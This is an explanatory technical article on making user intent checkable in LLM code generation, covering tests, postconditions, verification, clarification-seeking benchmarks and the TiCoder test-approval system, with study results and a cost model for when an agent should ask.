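# Formalizing user intent for code generation through tests and specifications

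## From a request to a program: what is left open and how it can be pinned down

Code generation means automatically producing a program from a description of what it should do. Since OpenAI's Codex model of 2021, the generator has usually been a large language model, and the description has usually been a few sentences of ordinary language, called the *request*. The *intent* is the behaviour the user wants from the program, whether or not the request states it. Requests rarely specify all of this behaviour, but a model given an incomplete request still returns a complete program. Intent formalization is the attempt to link the request to the program through something that a machine can check and a user can agree to, such as a worked example, a condition on the output, or a full mathematical description of the required behaviour.

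Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, an article from Microsoft Research, illustrates the problem with the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Take the list [1,2,3,2,4]. One user wants a single copy of each number and expects [1,2,3,4]. Another wants every number that occurs more than once to disappear altogether, and expects [1,3,4]. Both are fair readings of the English. A human programmer might ask, or might know from the surrounding work which one makes sense. A model typically returns this:

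```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

`dict.fromkeys` builds a table with one entry per distinct number, in order of first appearance, and `list` turns the entries back into a list. The program runs and looks right, but it is wrong for the user who expected [1,3,4].

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) takes this example from HumanEval, a widely used collection of small Python tasks. The intended answer there is [1,3,4], though Endres and colleagues acknowledge that many people would expect the other answer.

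### Tests, postconditions and what they let through

The easiest way to clarify the request is with a *test*, which pairs an input with its expected output. For example, `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4])` should return [1,3,4]. The one-line program returns [1,2,3,4] and fails. The *test oracle* is whatever decides if an output is right. Here it is the written value [1,3,4], but it could also be an assertion in the code or a user looking at the screen.

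The choice of input matters too. Both readings give [1,2,3] on the input [1,2,3], so a test with that input would not show which one the user meant. Programs that a model generates for the same request are *candidate programs*, and an input on which at least two of them give different outputs is a *distinguishing input*.

A test fixes the behaviour on one input. A *postcondition* is a condition that must hold of the output for every permitted input. Lahiri's postcondition for the [1,3,4] reading has two lines, given here with the variable renamed:

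```python
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The upper line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and the 2 in [1,2,3,4] violates it. The lower line requires every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the result, so a program that removes too many numbers fails.

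The word "permitted" refers to the *precondition*, a condition the input must meet for the program's behaviour to be defined. Here, the input must be a list of integers. The one-line program crashes on a list of lists, because Python does not accept a list as a key in such a table, but the request never covered that input. An *invariant* is a condition that holds at fixed points throughout a computation, not only at its end. For example, a program's list of customer numbers might never contain duplicates before or after any insertion or deletion. Lahiri thinks a single well-chosen invariant of this kind can replace hundreds of conditions on separate functions.

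All of these are *specifications*, statements of required behaviour. A *formal specification* is written in a language with exact meaning, so that a machine can check code against it. It can still reject too much or accept too much. A specification is *sound* if it accepts every behaviour the user would accept (Endres and colleagues call this "correct") and *complete* if it rejects every behaviour the user would reject. As they point out, every program satisfies the condition `true`, so it is sound but useless.

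The table below applies four checks to six possible outputs for the input [1,2,3,2,4]. The upper line on its own is a postcondition that GPT-4 wrote for Endres and colleagues. The rival condition is GPT-4's attempt to express the other reading, and it requires the input and output to contain the same number of distinct values.

| Output | Test: exactly [1,3,4] | Upper line alone | Both lines | Rival condition |
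|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1,2,3,4] | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| [] | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [4,3,1] | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1,1,3,4] | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1,2,3,2,4] | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The upper line alone accepts the empty list, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Adding Lahiri's lower line rules that program out, but the two lines together still accept a reversed result and a result with an extra 1. The rival condition accepts the unchanged input, so a program that removes no duplicates would satisfy it.

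The two-line postcondition is incomplete for a user who wants the numbers in their original order. For a user who does not care about order, the postcondition is complete, but the test is unsound because it rejects [4,3,1], which this user would accept. Soundness and completeness therefore both depend on the user's intent. Lahiri treats this as the central difficulty of the field, because the user is the only oracle for a specification.

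### Specifying and verifying

Lahiri distinguishes specification, which states what the code should do, from verification, which checks that the code does it, and lists three ways to verify. Testing runs the program on finitely many inputs. Run-time checks evaluate a condition during every real execution, which slows the program somewhat, and report a violation only when an input triggers it. Proof covers all permitted inputs and uses a *verifier*, a program that either proves that code meets its specification or reports that it cannot prove this.

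*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between a description of what a task should accomplish and a description of how to check a solution. It places unit tests in the second category, whereas Lahiri counts the expected output as a specification and running the test as verification. The two descriptions coincide for some tasks, such as the paper's example "solve x³ − x = 0", where anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. "Remove duplicates" has no such check, because the sentence does not determine which of the two lists is the answer.

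Lahiri orders specifications by how much behaviour they fix. Tests fix the least, because they determine behaviour only on the listed inputs. Code contracts, which are assertions in an ordinary programming language like the two Python lines above, fix more. A contract constrains the output for every input, but it is checked while the program runs, so the check covers only the inputs the program receives.

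Logical contracts belong to languages built for verification, such as Dafny, F* and Verus. In Dafny the two Python lines could become one:

```
ensures forall x :: x in result <==> multiset(numbers)[x] == 1
```

In words, a number is in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. A verifier checks this for all lists before the program runs. A proof is a stronger check than a run-time test, but the user has still specified only what the Python lines did, with the same gaps, so [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] still satisfy the specification.

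Domain-specific languages, small notations for one kind of task, are at the far end. Their specifications are complete enough for a compiler to produce the code from them. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, which uses language models to translate the prose of internet standards into a notation for data formats. A verified compiler then turns the notation into parsers, the programs that read incoming data. The system has produced parsers for 20 network formats. Because the code is generated from the specification, there is no separately written program to compare with it. The translation from prose can still be wrong, so 3DGen generates tests to look for errors in it.

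In practice the kinds support one another, since a few tests can show that a postcondition is wrong before anyone attempts a proof. Plain-language planning documents, such as those GitHub's Spec Kit organises, may help a team keep track of requirements, but they fall outside the range because no machine can check code against them.

### Misreadings, bugs and undecided questions

A program can fail its user for three different reasons, and the checks are not equally good at exposing them.

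The model may have misread the request, as with the one-line program, which correctly solves the wrong problem. A test that the user supplied or confirmed exposes this immediately, but a check that the model derives from its own reading does not. If the model writes a program that keeps one copy of each number, and then a postcondition that demands the same, every test against that postcondition passes and a verifier can prove the program correct for all lists. Stronger checking doesn't help when the specification comes from the same misreading as the program.

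The model may instead understand the request correctly but write a bug, in which case the strength of the checking matters a great deal. Suppose it returns `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) != 2]`. On [1,2,3,2,4] this gives [1,3,4], so the test passes, but on [5,5,5] it returns all three fives. The two-line postcondition, checked at run time as a code contract, catches the error on the first list that contains a number more than twice, which may be months after release. A verifier reports before release that it cannot prove that the program satisfies the postcondition.

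The user may also not have decided what they want. Someone who types "remove duplicates" may never have thought about the order of the result, and then neither [1,3,4] nor [4,3,1] is an error yet. A proof cannot reveal this, because there is no requirement for the program to violate, but a question to the user can. If two candidate programs return those two lists, a user who sees both has to choose one or say that the order does not matter. TiCoder, which asks users to approve or reject generated tests, relies on such disagreements between programs. An undecided requirement and a possible misreading both appear as two programs that return different outputs for the same input, so only the user's reply can distinguish them.

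### Programming by example, test-driven development and specification mining

Stating intent through examples predates language models. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, studied help forums for spreadsheet users and found that people mostly explained what they wanted by giving inputs and outputs. In one thread, a user wanted to extract the phone number from each row of messy text. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after a bracket, which failed on a row with no bracket. The second looked for the first hyphen and failed on a row with a hyphenated name. The third looked for the shape of a phone number, and this satisfied the user. Gulwani's tool replaced the expert by searching for programs that fit the examples, and typically needed one to four rounds. Because many programs fit any small set of examples, a later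 version, described in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (2012), ran all the fitting programs on the remaining rows and highlighted those where the outputs differed, which are called distinguishing inputs.

Two other traditions start from code that people are writing or have already written. In test-driven development, which dates from the mid-1990s, a programmer lists the cases the new behaviour must cover, turns one into a test, makes it pass, and adds new cases to the list as they turn up. Beck, in *Canon TDD*, warns against copying the program's computed output into the test as the expected value, because that defeats the double check. A model that writes tests by running its own program makes the same mistake. Specification mining infers rules from running programs, so programmers don't have to write them. Ammons, Bodík and Larus proposed this in *Mining Specifications*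 (2002) after observing that programmers were reluctant to write formal specifications, and they assumed that common behaviour is mostly correct. The method can find a rare bug in a program that usually behaves well, but it can't detect that a program misreads the request, since the rules it would infer from the one-line program are the rules of keeping one copy.

### Why the matter became urgent

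In 2021 a model suggested a line or a short block of code, and the programmer read it before accepting. Coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps, have changed that. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines of code, none written by hand, that a small team at OpenAI built in five months. People on the team may review changes but don't have to, and an agent can take a feature from a single prompt to the merge, the point at which a change enters the shared code. Lopopolo cautions that this depends heavily on the tooling built for that one product. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, reports in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) that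 people no longer read every line carefully, although a person still approves each merge.

These accounts come from people who make such tools, and public data give a more mixed picture. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though someone may have looked at them without leaving a record. In repositories that had both kinds, 29% of agent-written and 35% of human-written pull requests had no review. Their counts also imply that, in these repositories, a person reviewed about 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. The content of the comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written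 ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that review coverage is lower for agents' changes than for people's, but is improving over time.

So people may read agents' code about as often as they read one another's, which was never very often, while the amount of code grows. Other agents now do much of the reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of automated review sponsored the survey.

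Anthropic estimates that automated review would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. But a reviewing agent given only the same request, "remove duplicates", cannot tell which list the user expected any better than the agent that wrote the code.

Lahiri probably overstates the case in concluding that formal specifications are the only scalable way to check code against intent once people stop reading it. Lopopolo's team merges code with few barriers because mistakes are easy to correct, and later turns user complaints into new requirements. Osmani argues that how far a team can stop reading code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure. If "remove duplicates" is misread for a shopping list, the user has to ask again. In a payment system that was meant to keep one copy of each record, the same misreading deletes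 both copies of any payment that someone entered twice.

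## Detecting that a request is ambiguous and deciding whether to ask

A code generator that asked about every request would misread fewer of them, but it would be tiresome to use. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue in *ClarifyGPT* that a system should first determine whether a request needs clarifying. Their example is GPT-Engineer, an early open-source tool that asked questions about every request. When asked for a Python function to sort a list, it asked the user five questions, including which programming language they preferred, although only the sort order was unclear.

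### Comparing several programs

ClarifyGPT assumes that a clear request leads a model to write programs that behave alike, and that an unclear one leads to programs that behave differently. It checks this in five steps:

1. The model writes a few inputs for the requested function. Small random changes then multiply them. For example, a number goes up or down by one, or an item in a list appears a second time.
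2. The model writes several candidate programs for the request, with a setting that makes them vary.
3. The system runs every program on every input.
4. Programs with identical outputs on all inputs form a group. If there is only one group, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
5. If there are several groups, the model compares one program from each, works out which part of the request explains the difference, and writes questions about it. The system adds the answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

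The table shows what the third step might produce for "remove duplicates".

| Candidate program | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,2,4] | [3,1,3] | [5,5,5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,4] | [3,1] | [5] |
| `sorted(set(numbers))` | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,4] | [1,3] | [5] |
| `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]` | [1,2,3] | [1,3,4] | [1] | [] |
| `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) != 2]` | [1,2,3] | [1,3,4] | [1] | [5,5,5] |

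All four programs return the same output on [1,2,3], while [1,2,3,2,4] distinguishes the two readings. The first two programs differ on [3,1,3] because one sorts its result, which the user may or may not care about. The last two differ on [5,5,5] only because the last one has a bug, so there is nothing to ask the user.

Mu and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4 on 427 short Python tasks. It flagged 140 of them as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered the questions. Pass@1, the share of tasks for which the first program offered passed all the hidden tests, rose from 71% to 81%. The participants saw each task's unit tests and could read the answers off them, so the experiment measures how much correct answers help but provides little evidence about whether users can give them. The method also needs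 programs that take simple inputs and return a value, so it does not suit code that processes images or files.

### Bugs that look like ambiguity and misreadings that stay hidden

The check can flag a clear request as ambiguous when bugs make some of the programs behave differently. It can also miss an ambiguous request because the programs all come from the same model and may share a wrong reading, in which case ClarifyGPT finds a single group and asks nothing.

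*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to count both kinds of error. It contains 419 requests, each made by deleting one to three necessary details from a complete description of a programming problem, along with the question and answer that would fill each gap. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ClarifyGPT's method on these requests and on 80 complete ones, using four newer models that included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, only 17% of the method's questions addressed a real gap that was still open, and the method found 28% of the gaps. Simply instructing the models to ask when necessary produced fewer but better questions. Of these, 42% addressed a gap, and the models found 19% of the gaps.

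CONTRA reverses the order by starting from possible questions. The model lists as many as it can, with two plausible answers to each, and discards the questions that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer and runs all six on the same inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree on it, which usually keeps a bug in one program from affecting the result. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. For "remove duplicates", it would write programs for both readings, even if the model would normally choose the same one every time. It can still miss a reading if the model never lists a question about it.

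With this method, 45% of the questions addressed a gap and the system found 38% of the gaps. But the programs improved much less than the questions did. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA found 37% of the gaps, compared with 15% for the plain instruction, yet pass@1 rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. One possible reason is that the model fills many gaps correctly by guessing. It may even have memorized the original problems, which are public.

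### Requests made unclear on purpose

Earlier experiments had shown that models tend to write code when they should ask. In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) rewrote the 164 HumanEval tasks to be ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. In one task, a function has to add 1 to every number in a list. The ambiguous version reads "incremented by a number". The inconsistent version describes adding 1 but gives examples that add 2, and the incomplete version breaks off mid-sentence and has no examples. Including versions that combine these faults, there were 762 requests.

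When five models were told either to write code or to ask a question, they mostly wrote code. ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, asked questions on 14% of the requests, and its pass@1 fell from 66% on the original tasks to 31% on the rewritten ones. It asked on 32% of the incomplete requests but only 6% of those that were just ambiguous or just inconsistent. Not asking was sometimes reasonable. The ambiguous version above still has an example in which [1,2,3] becomes [2,3,4], so a careful reader can work out that the number is 1. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) reports that some of the rewritten tasks gave a model too little reason to ask, and provides a corrected set.

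Wu and Fard also built an agent that writes a program first and then looks for questions to ask about it. It asked questions on 73% of the altered requests and raised ChatGPT's pass@1 on them from 31% to 40%. But it also asked questions on original tasks that needed none. Each of those questions counted as a failure, and pass@1 on the original tasks dropped from 66% to 27%.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) moved from single functions to whole code repositories. They used GPT-4o to reduce 500 GitHub issues (reports of problems in a project) to vague summaries. Agents received the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user who could answer questions from the full text. When required to ask questions, agents solved up to 74% more issues than with the summary alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full issues.

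Agents were worse at noticing that they needed to ask. When a neutral instruction left the choice to Claude Sonnet 4, it asked no questions about 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary questions about 8% of the full issues. With an instruction that questions were critical to success, these figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instruction. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

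### How often newer agents ask

In the *ClarifyCodeBench* experiments, requests needed an average of 1.65 clarifying questions, but GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. With extra reasoning before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked even fewer, at 0.24. Three of the five models tested without extra reasoning always asked when the number of decimal places was missing, but none asked about more than one in eight missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie.

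Models vary widely in how often they ask the user for missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Low rates of asking for clarification are harder to interpret in real coding sessions, because many requests there need none. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Many of those complaints may be about bugs, so the 46% doesn't measure how often Claude Code misread a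 request.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports more favourable results from a much larger sample of Claude Code sessions. The agent asked questions more often than users interrupted it, whereas Baumann and colleagues find the opposite. The agent also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The two studies cover different users and periods, and Anthropic acknowledges that its agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Only 13% of the stops in its sample were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% offered a choice between approaches.

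### A question in words or a test

A system that has found an ambiguity in a request can ask about it in ordinary language or show the user a test. For "remove duplicates", it might ask, "Should a number that appears twice be kept once or removed entirely?" With a test, it would show the input [1,2,3,2,4] and ask whether [1,3,4] is the right output.

The question covers every list at once. Questions can also address matters that are hard to express as an input and an output. Fang and colleagues demonstrate a CONTRA plugin on a request to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The feature needs a newer version of another package than the library requires. Whether to raise the minimum version, warn users or silently disable the feature is a policy choice that a user can explain more easily in words.

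To answer a clarifying question, the user has to understand it and foresee what the answer means for cases they are not looking at. The model can then misread the answer. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, DeepSeek-v2 often asked about implementation details that a user could not be expected to know. Claude Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked mainly about behaviour. It needed four questions per issue, while Qwen 3 Coder needed six to obtain about as much information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and fill the model's context with irrelevant material.

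A test takes less effort to answer, because the user only has to judge one output. *ClarifyCodeBench* includes a request for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. With A = 2 and B = 3, the outputs are 25 and 7, and a user who knows which one they want doesn't need to think about how the request is worded. The system can also apply the reply mechanically, discarding the candidate programs that contradict it, as TiCoder does.

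However, a test settles the expected output for only one input. After a user confirms [1,3,4], the buggy program is still among the candidates, and it is still unclear whether the result should be sorted or keep its original order, because [1,3,4] is consistent with both. No published study appears to have given the same users both questions and tests for the same requests. A system could combine them, since the groups of programs that lead to a question also supply the outputs for a test.

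### When asking pays

Let *p* be the chance that the model's guess is wrong, *R* the minutes of rework that a wrong guess causes, and *c* the minutes that an interruption costs the user. A silent guess costs *p* × *R* on average. A question costs *c*, if the answer settles the matter. Asking is therefore cheaper than guessing silently when

*p* × *R* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *R*.

If an interruption takes 3 minutes and a mistake wastes 30, the agent should ask when the chance of a misreading exceeds 10%. If a mistake wastes only 5 minutes, the threshold is 60%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which the agent scores how much the request leaves open and must ask if the score reaches a set value. However, a single value cannot suit both a shopping list and a payment system, because mistakes in a payment system do more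 harm.

The agent can also state an assumption and carry on: "I kept one copy of each number. Tell me if repeated numbers should disappear." Suppose this takes *a* minutes to read, the user notices a wrong assumption with probability *d*, and an early correction takes *r* minutes. The average cost is then

*a* + *p* × (*d* × *r* + (1 − *d*) × *R*).

The table compares the three options for *p* = 20%, *c* = 3, *a* = 0.5, *d* = 80% and *r* = 5. These values are illustrative, and the times are in minutes.

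| Rework after an unnoticed mistake (*R*) | Guess silently | State the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 240 | 48.0 | 10.9 | 3.0 |

Guessing works best for trivial work, asking works best when a mistake would be serious, and for cases in between, stating an assumption is slightly better than asking. Stating an assumption loses this advantage if the program has already acted on it, for example by deleting payments, before the user reads the message and can correct it.

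The benefit of stating an assumption also depends on the user noticing when it is wrong. If users catch only one wrong assumption in five, the middle figure for stating it rises from 2.5 to 5.5 minutes, which is close to the figure for a silent guess. Agents' current reports may well be this unhelpful. Fang and colleagues examined 70 decisions that Claude Code reported after 40 small programming tasks. Only 3% of the reports explained what the request had left open, what the agent had chosen and what the alternative was. The CONTRA plugin raised this to 46%.

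Unnecessary questions also affect whether asking saves time. If only 17% of questions address a real gap, as with ClarifyGPT on the newer models, the user spends about 18 minutes on questions for every gap found. Suppose the model would guess wrongly at half of these gaps, and each wrong guess would take 30 minutes to rework. Finding a gap then saves 15 minutes on average, which is less than the time spent on questions. At CONTRA's 45%, the user spends under 7 minutes per gap, so asking saves time overall.

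Clarification may help little if it comes late. Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at different points while agents worked on tasks that required various software tools. When the goal was unclear and agents never received the missing information, they succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. This rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but was 39% when they learned it after 70% of the work. Supplying missing details about input data helped until about the halfway point, perhaps because agents can work out some of those details by exploring.

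## Clarifying a request by asking the user to confirm tests

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, clarifies requests only by asking the user to approve or reject tests. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced the system and evaluated it with a simulated user. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) added a study with real programmers.

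### From a request to approved tests

1. The user supplies the request and the function's header, which gives its name and parameters.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs. It also writes a set of tests, working from a version of the function with an empty body, so that a bug in one of the programs cannot influence them.
3. TiCoder shortens each test to its first assertion, because every further assertion is another way for the test to be wrong. It also runs the test's input through every program and adds a new test for each output that this produces.
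4. It runs every test on every program and records which programs pass, fail or crash.
5. It ranks the tests by how evenly they divide the programs and shows the user the top one.
6. The user answers that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the result is undefined. In one variant, a user who answers "fail" also gives the correct output.
7. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer and goes back to step 5.
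8. After a fixed number of questions, or when no tests are left, it returns the approved tests and the remaining programs. The programs that pass the most tests come first.

Step 3, from the 2022 version, copies the candidate programs' outputs into tests. Beck warns against this in test-driven development, but here the user still has to approve each test. Copying the outputs also guarantees at least one correct test for every input if any candidate program is correct.

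The rule for discarding programs depends on the answer. For a test with input *i* and expected output *o*, it is:

| Answer | Programs that TiCoder discards |
|---|---|
| Pass | every program that does not return *o* on *i* |
| Fail | every program that returns *o* on *i* |
| Fail, and the right output is *o′* | every program that does not return *o′* on *i* |
| Undefined | none |

When a user rejects a proposed test, giving the correct output can rule out more programs than answering "fail" alone. Suppose the user wants "remove duplicates" to keep one copy of each number, and TiCoder proposes that [5,5,5] should give an empty list. Answering "fail" rules out the program that returns an empty list but leaves a buggy one that returns all three fives. Adding that the correct output is [5] rules out the buggy program too. For a function that returns only true or false, the correction adds no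 information, since rejecting one value implies the other.

The plain answer takes less effort and also works for tests that have no single expected output, such as a check that removing the top item from a stack returns the item just added.

The user answers "undefined" when a test's input is outside the precondition, such as −4 for a function that takes square roots of non-negative numbers. The user can also give this answer for tests whose result changes between runs, such as one that expects today to be Sunday.

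### Which test to show first

Let *p* be the number of remaining programs that pass a test and *f* the number that fail it. The test's score is

min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*),

or 0 if every program crashes. With 100 programs left, a test that 50 pass and 50 fail scores 1, and either answer discards 50 programs. A test that 90 pass and 10 fail scores 0.11. Rejecting it would discard 90 programs, but approving it would discard only 10. The rule makes sense if every program is equally likely to be right. Entropy-based selection is an alternative that can weigh the programs differently.

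Lahiri and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a function that should return true if a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The model's description was vaguer and omitted the number of runs allowed. Of three candidate programs, c1 wrongly accepts a capital letter at the start, c2 wrongly accepts more than two runs, and c3 is correct. Of three tests, t3 expects the right output, while t1 and t2 expect the wrong one. For example, t2 expects true for "aa_bb_cc".

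| | t1 | t2 | t3 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | pass | pass | pass | 3 |
| c2 | fail | pass | pass | 2 |
| c3 | fail | fail | pass | 1 |
| Score of the test | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | |
| User's answer | fail | fail | pass | |

Before the user has answered anything, TiCoder orders the programs by the number of tests they pass. This puts c1 first and c3, the only correct program, last. The incorrect programs rank higher because they pass incorrect tests.

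If TiCoder shows t2 first, the user rejects it, which removes c1 and c2 and leaves only c3. If it shows t1 first, the user's rejection removes only c1. Of the remaining two programs, c2 passes t2 and c3 fails it, so t2 now scores 1, and a second rejection leaves c3. Starting with t1 therefore takes two questions instead of one, but the two tests initially have the same score, and preferring t2 would require already knowing which programs were wrong.

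Neither route leaves the user with an approved test, because TiCoder keeps only the tests that the user accepts. The copied outputs help with this. Running "aa_bb_cc" through c3 gives false, and if the user approves a test that expects false, TiCoder removes the same two programs. The user can then keep that test and rerun it whenever someone changes the code.

The score ignores crashes, on the assumption that the user would probably call such a test undefined. This can waste a question. One task in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, asks for a function called `zero_count`, and the top-ranked test calls it with an empty list. Of 80 distinct programs, 8 passed this test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The score was 8/11, or 0.73, the highest of any test. But the reference solution also crashes, because it divides by the length of the list, so the right answer is "undefined", which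 eliminates no programs. When three quarters of the programs crash on an input, the request probably doesn't cover it, and a better score would take this into account.

### Results with a simulated user

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 427 MBPP tasks and on HumanEval. Each model generated 100 programs and 50 tests per task. The reference solution was used to simulate the user's answers. If it returned the test's expected output, the answer was "pass", and if it crashed, the answer was "undefined". The table gives pass@1 in percent with pass/fail answers for four of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

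| Model and dataset | No questions | One question | Five questions | Tasks with a right program among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, MBPP | 48.25 | 68.42 | 81.97 | 89.75 |
| CodeGen2.5-7B, MBPP | 28.32 | 50.27 | 69.58 | 84.74 |
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 30.49 | 51.66 | 74.37 | 91.49 |
| CodeGen-6B, HumanEval | 11.41 | 15.32 | 29.56 | 43.55 |

When the simulated user also corrected wrong outputs, code-davinci-002 reached about 87% on MBPP after five questions. The abstract of the 2024 paper reports an average gain of 45.97 percentage points across models and datasets, but the gains in its results table average less than 40 points.

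The last column shows the highest score TiCoder could reach, because it only chooses among programs the model has already written. For code-davinci-002 on MBPP, five user answers close about four fifths of the gap between the starting score and that maximum. The model could usually write a correct program but had no way to pick it out. CodeGen-6B wrote no correct program for more than half of the HumanEval tasks, so user answers could not have helped with those.

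These figures are an upper bound, since the simulated user answers every question correctly. The models are also old, and OpenAI withdrew public access to code-davinci-002 in March 2023. With GPT-4-32k, a later model, one answer raised pass@1 on MBPP from 67% to 82%. Putting a test in that model's prompt raised it only to 78%, and including all of a task's tests raised it to 81%. A model may still generate programs that fail a test in its prompt, but filtering with that test removes them.

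The starting point of 48% also makes the first question look more valuable than it was, because it is an average over programs generated with a setting that makes them vary. When Lahiri and colleagues turned the variation off and took a single program, the model scored 62% on MBPP, and their version of TiCoder reached 71% after one question. CodeT, which ranks programs and generated tests by how well they agree and asks the user nothing, scored 64%. On HumanEval, CodeT scored 59%, compared with 55% for TiCoder after one question, but TiCoder overtook it after the second.

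The choice of tests mattered more than the number of questions. Five questions about tests in random order brought pass@1 on MBPP to 72%, about as high as a single well-chosen question, while five well-chosen questions brought it to 86%. The ranking could still be improved, since a ranker with information about which programs were wrong would have gained up to 14 more points from the first question.

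The user also gets some tests to keep. On MBPP, the first test TiCoder showed was correct for 61% of tasks. Within ten questions, it found a correct test for 87% of tasks, needing 1.7 questions on average.

### The study with programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues recruited nine people from academia and six from industry for the user study, though Lahiri later described all 15 as professional developers. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different assistant. The first assistant showed five programs and no tests. The second showed two tests, one after the other, and asked whether each should pass or fail. The third showed the inputs from those two tests and asked for the output of each. The second and third assistants then removed the programs that contradicted the participant's answers.

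The tasks were the underscore function, finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and finding the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers. Participants had up to 15 minutes to say which program, if any, was right. They could run the programs but not edit them.

| | No tests | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
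| Mean time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported cognitive load (0–100) | 45.46 | 28.00 | 29.52 |

The improvement from judging tests was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement from supplying outputs and the differences in time were not. Both kinds of test significantly reduced participants' reported cognitive load, which combined ratings of mental demand, effort, pace, stress and success. Participants without tests sometimes struggled to ask what a task meant until they had made up an example. One first asked whether the product in the third task was of "just two numbers", then settled the point by asking about the list 1, 2, 4, 1.

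Supplying an output was harder than judging one. For the list [1,2,4,6], the smallest missing number is 0, because the task says to count from 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but when participants had to supply the output themselves, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3. Those who agreed may have worked out the answer or just accepted a plausible number, and Fakhoury and colleagues caution that they might also have accepted 3 had it been proposed. But both tests for the underscore function proposed a wrong output, such as true for "Hello_world", and everyone who judged them rejected both.

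Several features of the study's design favour the assistants with tests. People without tests had five programs to choose from, while those who had answered correctly had three or four, which raised the chance of a blind guess being right from one in five to at most one in three. That difference is too small to explain a rise from 0.40 to 0.84, but having fewer programs to read also leaves more time for each. Removing programs is part of what TiCoder does, so this is a real benefit, but the study cannot separate it from the benefit of seeing the tests.

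The researchers had also chosen the two tests in advance, so that each caught at least one wrong program and at most two. They made sure the five programs included a correct one. In ordinary use, a question may not eliminate any programs, as with `zero_count`, and all the programs may be wrong.

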